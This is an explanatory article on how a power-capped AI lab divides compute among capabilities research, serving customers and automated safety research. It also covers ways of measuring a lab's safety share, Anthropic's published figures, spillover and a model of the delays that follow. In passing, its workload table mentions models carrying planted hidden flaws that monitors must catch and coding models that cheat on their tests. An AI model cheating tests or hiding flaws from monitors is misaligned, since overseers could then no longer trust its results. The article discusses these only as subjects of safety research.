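# Dividing a fixed power budget between automated alignment research and capabilities research

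## Why a fixed power budget sets safety and capabilities work against each other

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run them on specialised chips in data centres, and a data centre can do only as much computing as its electricity supply allows. A company short of electricity has to divide it among serving customers, research that makes the next model more capable, and research meant to keep models safe. The amount of safety research a company did used to depend mainly on whom it hired. It increasingly depends on electricity, because AI systems are taking over work in both safety and capabilities research and need chips and power to do it.

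A power cap limits the electricity a developer can draw for its chips over some period, regardless of how much money it has or how many chips it owns. Under such a cap, any power used for safety research is unavailable for other work.

### From electricity to compute

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit its data, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10^26 operations in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research group Epoch AI. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, the run would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in a reasonable time by spreading the work over hundreds of thousands of chips, each doing trillions of operations a second.

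Compute is the computing work those chips do, counted in chip-hours with an adjustment for the quality of the chip. It is a simple product:

compute = power at the chips × hours run × work done per unit of electricity

A power cap fixes the first term. The hours are close to fixed as well, since a busy lab already runs its chips around the clock. Only the last term can grow much, and it grows as better chips come out.

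The chips get less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre, and cooling takes much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates the power needs of the world's AI chips by multiplying their rated power by 2.5, which allows for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. At that ratio, a lab whose chips need 1,000 megawatts needs about 2,500 megawatts for the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt) of site power with the supply of around a million US homes, so this lab would use as much power as about 2.5 million homes.

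### What a lab does with its compute

Capabilities research is work that makes models more able, including experiments, data generation and training. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training runs for released models took less than a quarter of the money spent on research and development compute, according to Ostrovsky. The rest went on experiments, abandoned work and unreleased models. A capabilities team that gets less power can therefore still train its flagship model, but it has to run fewer or smaller experiments beforehand.

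Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. For example, researchers might train a model to have a hidden flaw and then test whether a monitoring method catches it. This requires the same chips and much of the same software as a capabilities experiment. Companies tend to report a wider category, safety research, which also includes work on misuse and oversight.

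Customer inference means running finished models for paying and free users. One chatbot response takes about 100 trillion operations, and an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) uses far more. This work brings in the revenue, and it can't be put off until the researchers finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's capacity had fallen behind demand, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers facing usage limits and outages. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want, so even a well-run lab will sometimes buy too little.

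Suppose a lab has 1,000 megawatts at its chips. It gives 500 to capabilities research, 50 to safety research and 450 to customer inference, and is considering raising safety to 150. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple, but the scale is realistic. With overhead, the lab would need about 2.5 gigawatts. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026.

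Safety research gets 5% of all the lab's power, or 9% of its research power, so a figure for the lab's safety share means little unless the total is also given.

### When agents do the research

In a human research group, safety and capabilities compete mostly for talent. A lab can expand its safety work by hiring more safety researchers, without taking chips from other teams, at least until the new staff want to run large experiments. The number of experiments they can devise, set up and interpret limits how much compute they can use, so a team of thirty might leave most of a 150-megawatt allocation idle.

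Automated alignment research, in which AI agents propose, run and interpret much of the work, lifts that ceiling. An agent's thinking is inference, which runs on the same sort of chips that serve customers, and its experiments need additional chips. Doubling the number of agents requires more compute but no recruitment. The same is true of agents that do capabilities research.

Agents are also much easier to reassign than human researchers. A lab can move a thousand of them from hunting for deceptive behaviour to tuning a training recipe by changing their instructions, while people who have spent ten years in one field cannot switch so quickly. Managers can therefore revise the balance between safety and capabilities every week by reallocating power, whereas labs once settled it slowly through hiring. People still choose directions and check results, and a lab could run short of people before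 it runs short of power. But the more of the work agents do, the more closely the division of research follows the division of power.

### Power, chips and money

A shortage of money or chips would also force choices, but a lab can ease those shortages in ways that don't work under a power cap. If it lacks money, a donor or a government can pay for extra safety compute without taking any from other research. If it lacks chips, it can keep its old ones running alongside the new. Under a power cap, the lab has no power to run the extra chips a donor pays for, and its old chips use power with which newer ones could do more.

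Money does not currently seem to be the tighter limit for the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google or the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on most of this debt if payments stopped, but investors lent $4.5 billion without such a promise. The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, 100 megawatts would cost up to $5 billion, which the Anthropic deals suggest a leading lab could borrow.

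Compute can keep growing under a power cap because AI hardware is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that its energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. In the records in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months and its power every ten, which implies about 43% more compute per watt each year. At these rates, a capped lab that kept replacing its chips would double its compute in about two years.

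Efficiency gains alone multiply compute by less than three over three years, which is slow by the industry's standards. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, mainly by tripling its power. Three years at that pace would multiply compute by about 64.

These gains can hide how much compute capabilities research loses to safety. Suppose the example lab cuts capabilities research from 500 megawatts to 400 over a year in which its chips become 40% more efficient. Without the cut, the capabilities team would have ended the year with 40% more compute than it started with. It still ends with 12% more, so it may not feel that it has lost anything.

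### Whether power is the limit

The best-known testimony comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) quotes him adding that chip supply was not the issue. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, quotes Huang calling every future data centre power-limited and Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. These companies want governments to help them get power, and TechRadar's account of Nadella's remarks notes that OpenAI was urging a massive expansion of US generating capacity. Their statements therefore deserve some discount, although a chief executive gains little by telling investors that he has bought chips he cannot use.

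Some data centres also stand empty because they lack power. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two in Santa Clara, California. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and the local utility expected to finish upgrading its system in 2028. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility warned that some connections could take seven years. The Santa Clara buildings are small, at 48 megawatts each, and are meant to serve local cloud customers who need fast responses, so they are better evidence about the grid than about the frontier labs.

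According to Gillett, the country has enough energy, and the problem is connecting to it. Grid operators must study how each new plant or data centre will change the flow of power, and they have a backlog of these studies. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Developers have started to adjust. They added 25 gigawatts of projects to their US plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, according to figures from the analysts Wood Mackenzie in *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026). Only a third of the 241 gigawatts then planned was under active development. By September 2026, some data centres had to choose between waiting years for full service and accepting a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years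 to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an insurance executive, Kathryn Burke, who expects 50 to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year timeline that companies hope for. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on American compute.

Yet companies are still building. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, though a shortage of power may not have caused the delays.

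Ostrovsky thinks US power supply will "probably" keep up. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford high prices for power, and it can get that power without relying on the grid. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The grid also has spare capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report which found room for roughly 100 gigawatts of new data centres in the near term without new power plants or lines. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, giving up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, but adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

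The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled by considering how long the cap lasts. Over a few months, a lab is limited to its existing power connections. Over two or three years, it can build new capacity, generate its own power or move. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but slow for research that agents can run day and night. Power therefore looks like a real limit when planning for any single year, but a weak one over longer periods.

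### Renting what others hold

A lab that needs compute quickly can also take over capacity that already has power. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. Adding xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta probably still brings the total to less than half. The rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and other workloads, and much of it is for rent.

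For a company like Anthropic, the power cap behaves more like a steeply rising price than a fixed limit. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. It is also gathering 1.43 gigawatts across five sites with several developers, each of which brings its own power connection. Renting also gets harder as the leading labs grow. Hourly prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing a third faster than the world's stock of compute, they will hold around 80% of it within five years.

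A country cannot relieve a power shortage through a deal like Anthropic's, which moved computing power from one American company to another and added no electricity to the national supply. If the whole country is short of power, any power one lab gains has to come from another user. Over time, though, developers can get around even a national cap by building abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States in May 2025, and it describes Gulf states using energy and capital to attract developers as limits in the United States tighten.

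A soft cap does not remove the conflict inside a lab. Suppose the example lab rents another 100 megawatts and gives all of it to safety. The capabilities team keeps its 500, but it could have used the new 100 as well, so the two teams still compete for it. The exception is power that only safety research can use, such as compute that a government grants on that condition.

If the example lab raises safety from 50 to 150 megawatts by taking power from capabilities research, that research drops from 500 to 400 megawatts, a fifth less. How much delay follows depends on how closely progress tracks compute. The claim that any safety share directly slows capabilities also depends on the assumptions that the power comes from capabilities research, rather than from the 450 megawatts that serve customers, and that nothing the safety agents learn makes models more capable.

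## Measuring how a lab's power is divided now

Anthropic estimates that it used about 6% of its research compute for safety during one week in July 2026. No other leading lab appears to have published such a figure. The same chip use can yield very different shares depending on the unit a lab chooses, the total it divides by, and the work it counts as safety.

### Choosing a unit

A lab can measure compute in megawatt-hours, dollars, or chip-hours adjusted for chip quality. These measures would all give the same safety share if every team used identical chips bought at the same price, but large labs own several generations of hardware. Suppose the example lab's safety team uses its 50 megawatts to run older chips, which do half as much computing per unit of electricity as everyone else's and cost 70% as much per megawatt.

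| Unit | Safety's share of research | Safety's share of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Megawatt-hours | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Dollars | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| Quality-adjusted chip-hours | 4.8% | 2.6% |

Under a power cap, megawatt-hours are the natural unit for measuring how much power safety research takes from other teams. Adjusted chip-hours are a better guide to how much research the safety team can do. A lab that promised safety a share of its power could keep that promise by giving the safety team old hardware, although the lab would then get less computing from its limited electricity.

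Dollars are the least useful of the three measures here. Rental prices for AI chips have been rising, so a team working under an old contract looks cheaper than one doing the same work under a new contract.

Multiplying chip-hours by the power each chip draws gives the electricity used. Nvidia rates its H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 chip-hours on H100s use at most 70 megawatt-hours at the chips. Adjusting for chip quality takes more judgement, because a new chip may be much faster than an old one at training but only somewhat faster at serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies convert all their chip-hours to "H100-equivalents" and publish the conversion ratios. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and recommends policy.

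### Choosing a total

The example lab uses 5% of all its power and 9% of its research power for safety. It could also measure safety's share of the power used for AI-driven research alone, meaning research in which agents do most of the work. If 250 of its 550 research megawatts go to AI-driven research, including 30 of the 50 megawatts for safety, that share is 12%.

Safety's share of all compute shows what the whole company gives up, including compute that could serve customers. Its share of research compute is better for comparing safety with capabilities. Its share of the compute for AI-driven research helps show whether the lab is automating safety work as quickly as capabilities work. If safety received 9% of all research compute but only 3% of the compute for AI-driven research, the lab would be leaving safety mostly to its human staff while agents sped up its other research.

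Safety's share can also change when the safety team's compute hasn't. Suppose a 200-megawatt training run ends and the lab lends the run's chips to customers for a month. Research then drops from 550 to 350 megawatts, so safety's share of research rises from 9% to 14%, although its share of all compute is still 5%. A lab should therefore report safety's share of more than one total, and measure over a period long enough to include both training runs and the gaps between them.

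### Sorting workloads and counting idle chips

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could do the sorting. It would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which type of chip, for how long, and with what code and data. If an agent launched the job, the job's entry and the agent's entry would link to each other. These links matter when agents do the research, because an agent's reasoning and its experiments may run on different machines at different times. AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories, with people doing some of the sorting by hand.

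The result would be a Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure (VCAD), a regular public report that an outside auditor checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests separating AI research, safety research and inference for customers. Dean and Larsen use finer categories, and give an invented example of what a company might publish:

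| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Research with minimal benefit to capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% |

Safety's share of this company's compute is 4%, or 8% if the misuse classifiers count. Without the classifiers, its share of research compute is 4 out of 68, or 6%. The 2% for customer traffic is listed separately because a company can serve a customer and collect training data in the same step. Dean and Larsen add it to the 64% for capabilities research.

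Idle compute includes spare chips kept in case others fail, chips under repair, and new racks the company hasn't started using. Leaving all of it out of the total raises safety's share in this example only slightly, from 4% to 4.3%.

Chips that a team has reserved but isn't using are a bigger problem. Suppose the example lab assigns 150 megawatts of chips to safety, but its researchers have only enough experiments to keep 60 megawatts busy. The lab would report a safety share of 15% if it counted all assigned chips, but less than 7% (60 of 910 megawatts) if it counted only chips in use. Metering electricity corrects part of this error, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

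### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company reported how much of its AI research is now done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. It included compute partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

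By Anthropic's figures, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026 went to safety research. Safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only AI-driven research, according to two Chinese news reports, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) and 吕's *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead interprets the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind. That seems less likely, because Anthropic also reported that its model Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the company's AI research work, which would be odd if AI-driven research used so little of the compute. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the 90% is a share of work, not chip-hours.

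If the 12% is safety's share of AI-driven research, then AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute. This is because the safety work within it can't exceed all safety work, which was 6% of the total. Safety's share of the remaining research was then below 6%. Large training runs may explain why it was lower there, since they use a great deal of compute and are mostly for capabilities research.

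Anthropic measured AI's part in its research separately. It drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the work in the sample ran without people. According to 吕, about 30,000 agents were working inside the company at any moment.

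Anthropic considers its 6% estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute used by safety classifiers, which screen the use of its models. Anthropic also warned that share of compute is a poor measure of overall effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model.

The warning is reasonable for research that people do. Someone studying how a trained model represents a lie may need a few dozen chips for a day, while a training run can occupy tens of thousands for months. A lab could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses only 6% of its compute. But the warning applies less as agents take over the research, because all of an agent's work uses compute. If thousands of agents could usefully work on safety and the lab assigns them to capabilities instead,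 a low safety share reflects the lab's priorities more than the nature of the work.

A single week is also a small sample. The safety share would have been lower than usual if Anthropic was in the middle of a large training run that week, and higher if it was between runs. The company calls its measurements prototypes and says that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks.

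### From research compute to all compute

If Anthropic, like the example lab, used 55% of its compute for alignment and capabilities research combined, then 6% of its research compute would be 3.3% of all its compute. Anthropic's research share is probably higher than 55%.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The lab is presumably Anthropic, whose share-sale filing Gan quotes elsewhere. If research took exactly 73% of compute, safety would get 4.4% of the total. The true share could be lower, because free users, idle chips and internal office work may use some of that 73%, or higher, because 73% is a minimum. A fair estimate is 3% to 5% of all compute, although this combines compute use over one week with spending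 over a longer period.

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of the money involved. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the $8.945 billion was for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. If the July week was typical, safety research's share of 3.3% to 4.4% would be about $300 million to $390 million of that expense. That is a large research budget by most standards, and about 2% of revenue.

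Accounts are unlikely to produce a much finer split. In a passage that Gan quotes, the filing describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that customers, staff and researchers all draw on. The same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment overnight. Accountants have to apportion its cost by some rule, but a log of jobs would record directly what the chip did.

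The example lab gives 50% of its power to capabilities, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan's economic model, following an example from the AI Futures Project, starts from the same division. Customers seem to get a larger share here than in the figures above. If 73% of the power went elsewhere, they would get at most 270 megawatts instead of 450. Safety also gets more than in Anthropic's estimate of 6% of research power, which would give it 33 megawatts instead of 50.

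### What is known about OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published the share of its compute that goes to safety research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of how five large developers, including OpenAI, divide their compute among research, training and inference, but it has no separate category for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but a pledge about future use doesn't measure how compute is actually divided.

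A more recent 20% figure covers safety monitoring but is easy to confuse with a share for safety research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's August 2026 statement that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute. Monitoring models while they work may prevent accidents, but it doesn't by itself show how to build a safer model.

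Counting monitoring as safety research would greatly increase the example lab's safety share. Suppose the lab monitored all its capabilities research at that rate, within the same 500 megawatts. About 417 megawatts would go to the research and 83 to monitoring it. Adding the 83 to the safety team's 50 would raise the safety share from 5% of the lab's total power to 13%, with no new safety research.

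Outsiders don't have compute figures, so they have tried counting publications instead. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each as safety work or not from its title. Between the start of each collection and 2025, the share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The samples were small enough that the three companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

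The result for Anthropic is probably too low. A commenter pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. All three companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Finke acknowledges that the link between publications and real priorities is doubtful. Publications are an even weaker guide to how power is divided, because a blog post counts once no matter how many chips the experiment used.

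### What counts as safety work

Dean and Larsen count compute as spent on capabilities research if the work it supports has "any positive capabilities effects", even when that work also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these. Anthropic's estimate is similar in that it leaves out work that serves both purposes.

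A lab could instead sort jobs by intent, counting a job as safety research if its purpose was to make models safer. Most people use the word "research" this way. For example, they would say that a cancer researcher who accidentally discovered a better glue was doing cancer research.

The choice can make more difference than the unit or the total. Here is one way that the example lab might be using its 550 megawatts of research power, with invented sizes:

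| Workload | Megawatts | By effects | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing how a finished model represents a lie | 10 | Safety | Safety |
| Testing whether monitors catch a model with a planted flaw | 20 | Safety | Safety |
| Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon | 20 | Safety | Safety |
| Using human feedback to train a model to do what users intend | 40 | Capabilities | Safety |
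| Training models to find mistakes in other models' code | 30 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Teaching a coding model not to cheat on its tests | 20 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Filtering dangerous biology out of training data | 10 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Experiments and training for the next flagship model | 400 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Total for safety | | 50 | 150 |

Safety gets 9% of research power if the lab sorts work by its effects, and 27% if it sorts by intent. The lab could therefore announce that it had raised safety's power from 50 megawatts to 150 when it had only switched from the first method to the second.

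All four disputed jobs have a real safety purpose. A model that finds mistakes in code can help people supervise agents whose work they couldn't check alone, but it can also help the lab write better code. A model that cheats on its tests is both untrustworthy and bad at programming. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as capabilities research, even though removing dangerous biology makes a model less capable in one respect. If a lab could filter as much as it liked in the name of safety, it could use the same compute to select better training data in general.

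Jobs can also change category later. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon has little effect on capabilities as long as the lab only reads the results. If the lab then uses the tests as training exercises, they become capabilities work under the effects rule.

Counting by intent relies on the lab to say what its intentions are, so a manager with a safety quota to fill can describe almost any project as safety work. An agent's instructions provide a written record of its purpose, but whoever writes them can easily add a sentence about safety.

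Counting by effects makes relabelling harder and leaves out work the lab would probably have done anyway. A company doesn't need a safety budget to teach its coding model to stop cheating, since customers will complain if the model cheats. But counting this way also gives a lab no credit for some of the most useful safety research, since companies are most likely to adopt alignment methods that also improve the product. It also gives the lab a reason to favour projects with no practical use.

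The word "any" is a further difficulty. Almost every discovery about how models work could help somebody improve one, so a strict reading would exclude nearly all safety research. Dean and Larsen apply a looser standard, elsewhere defining non-capabilities research as work with "minimal" benefits to capabilities, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. They want to prevent a lab from using its safety compute for work that greatly advances capabilities. To let readers judge how each company classifies its research, they would have it describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

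Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the simplest rule, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities. They then add exemptions, including ones for "narrow safety activities" and narrow product development. The exemptions let a lab spend its remaining compute on safety and on serving the public. If people can't agree on where the exemptions end, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping these two.

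The definition errs on the side of overstating capabilities research, because it is meant to slow AI progress even when companies try to get around it. It also excludes activities that use very little compute. That is sensible for a power budget, since misclassifying a project that runs on a few chips has almost no effect.

The effects rule is better than the intent rule for calculating how much a safety share slows capabilities research, provided it exempts work that benefits capabilities only slightly. An intent-based figure is still worth publishing beside it. A lab with 50 megawatts by effects and 150 by intent is putting more effort into safety than a lab with 50 by both, even though the extra 100 megawatts may not slow its capabilities research. Anthropic's 6% would also rise under an intent rule, but the size of the rise can't be worked out from the estimate because the company left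 out dual-purpose work.

Labs need to report safeguards that run alongside customer traffic separately. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, misuse classifiers take 4% of all compute, which would be 40 megawatts at the example lab. Counting them as safety would raise safety's share of all power from 5% to 9% if work is classified by its effects, or from 15% to 19% if it is classified by intent. The classifiers protect the public, but their use grows with the number of customers, so a lab could report a rising safety share just because its product was selling well.

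### Spillover

Spillover is the gain in capabilities that results from safety work. The best-known example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

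Both sorting rules treat a job as entirely safety or entirely capabilities, while spillover is a matter of degree. A simple way to represent it is to ask how much a megawatt of safety research advances capabilities, compared with a megawatt of capabilities research. Call this fraction s. Then:

effective capabilities power = capabilities power + s × safety power

Suppose the example lab moves 100 megawatts from capabilities to safety. With no spillover, effective capabilities power falls from 500 to 400 megawatts, a drop of 20%. If s is 0.2, it falls from 510 to 430, or 16%. If s is 0.5, it falls from 525 to 475, less than 10%. If s is 1, it doesn't fall at all, because a megawatt used for safety research would advance capabilities as much as one used for capabilities research.

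Spillover also makes it riskier to fix a safety share in advance. In Gan's model, a regulator must choose constant shares before learning how well safety research works. The regulator loses little by committing early if safety work has no effect on capabilities. It loses more when there is spillover, because spillover changes how much a given share slows the lab, and therefore which shares the regulator can accept.

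The fraction s will differ between projects, and a lab could estimate it for some of them. It might train two small models, one with a method from the safety team and one without, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. A method that cut the compute needed by a tenth would be a large spillover, whatever its inventors intended. This test would miss slower effects, such as a safety finding that gives a capabilities researcher a new idea a year later.

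## Calculating how much a safety share delays capabilities

In Gan's economic model, cutting a lab's capabilities power by a fifth slows its research by less than a fifth. Reducing the example lab's capabilities research from 500 megawatts to 400 would delay a milestone 18 months away by 1.3 to 2.1 months. The delay is 1.3 months if the lab's compute keeps doubling every six months, 2.1 months if it stops growing, and about 1.9 months if a power cap leaves better chips as the only source of growth. All three figures depend on a guess about how strongly research responds to compute. Other defensible guesses would halve the 1.9-month delay or nearly double it.

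### How the pace of research depends on compute

Gan follows a lab from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering to the point at which it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project estimates that a lab nobody slows down would cover this stretch in 18 months, and Gan adopts that figure. The pace of research along the way is:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

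| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability of the lab's best model | 0 at the start, 1 at the end |
| t | Months since the start | |
| x | Share of the lab's compute that goes to capabilities research | 50% before any cut (written x₀) |
| K | The lab's total compute, as a multiple of what it had at the start | Doubles every six months |
| G | Monthly growth rate of K, so that K = e^(Gt) | 0.116 |
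| ε | Compute elasticity | 0.5 |
| φ(F) | How fast a model of capability F does research with a given amount of compute | Ten times higher at the end than at the start |
| T | Months from start to end without a cut | 18 |

Cutting compute from x₀ to x multiplies the pace of research by m = (x/x₀)^ε, where ε is the elasticity. With an elasticity of one half, the pace rises with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. For the example lab, which loses 20% of its power, m is the square root of 400/500, or 0.894, so its research slows by about 11%.

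Extra compute brings diminishing returns partly because experiments run in parallel tend to overlap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes". A lab that loses compute would also presumably drop its least promising experiments first.

The term φ(F) represents AI speeding up AI research. In Gan's model, this feedback doesn't add to the delay, even though a slowed lab has weaker AI to do its research at every date. The lab still passes through the same levels of capability, with the same AI at each level as it would have had otherwise, and each level takes the same amount of research effort. Gan can therefore calculate the delay without knowing φ.

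### Deriving the delay

Research effort here means (x × K)^ε added up over time. Getting from F = 0 to F = 1 takes a fixed total of it. When compute grows at rate G, the effort a lab puts in each month grows at the slower rate γ = ε × G. Over T months at its original share, the lab accumulates:

x₀^ε × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

A lab with the smaller share x needs more time, T′, to accumulate the same total:

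x^ε × (e^(γT′) − 1) / γ = x₀^ε × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

Cancelling γ and dividing by x₀^ε leaves an equation that Gan calls the research clock, because it measures time in accumulated research instead of months:

m × (e^(γT′) − 1) = e^(γT) − 1

Solving for T′ gives the new finishing date:

T′ = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γT) − 1) / m)

The delay is T′ − T. If compute doesn't grow, the formula reduces to T′ = T/m. The example lab then finishes in 18/0.894 = 20.1 months, which is 2.1 months late.

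With compute doubling every six months and an elasticity of one half, monthly effort doubles every twelve months. Over 18 months it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so e^(γT) − 1 is 1.83. Dividing by 0.894 gives 2.04, and adding 1 gives 3.04. At that rate, effort takes 19.3 months to grow 3.04-fold, so the lab finishes 1.3 months late.

### Three rates of growth

Gan calculates the delay from halving the research share, both when compute doubles every six months and when it does not grow. The same formula gives the other figures in this table. The middle row represents a lab with fixed power and steadily improving chips.

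| Growth in compute | Compute after 18 months | Delay, 500 to 400 MW | Delay, 500 to 250 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 8 times the start | 1.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 40% a year | 1.7 times the start | 1.9 months | 6.3 months |
| None | Same as the start | 2.1 months | 7.5 months |

The megawatts in the first row represent shares of a growing total, because no lab could multiply its compute by eight in 18 months on fixed power.

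Doubling every six months is fast even for this industry. Gan points out that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure grew at that rate, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, but Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs, and spending isn't the same as physical compute. A Stanford report, which Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) summarises, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the example lab's delay would be 1.4 months.

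The 40% for better chips comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find faster improvement. They estimate that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption doubled only every 15 years. Together these rates imply about 55% more computing per watt each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that earlier estimates were lower because the studies gave too much weight to chips that few people use, or left out the special circuits that perform most AI computation.

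*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives an estimate in between. In its figures, the energy per 16-bit operation falls by 31% a year, so the same amount of electricity supports 45% more computing each year. The energy per operation falls by 42% a year if each chip uses the least precise arithmetic it supports, but a lab can only use that arithmetic for work that tolerates the rounding.

The choice among these rates barely affects the result. The example lab's delay is 1.8 months instead of 1.9 at 55% a year, and 1.7 at the fastest rate. Chip designers also have more reason than before to keep the improvement going. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), they now value performance per watt above performance per dollar because power for new data centres has become so hard to secure.

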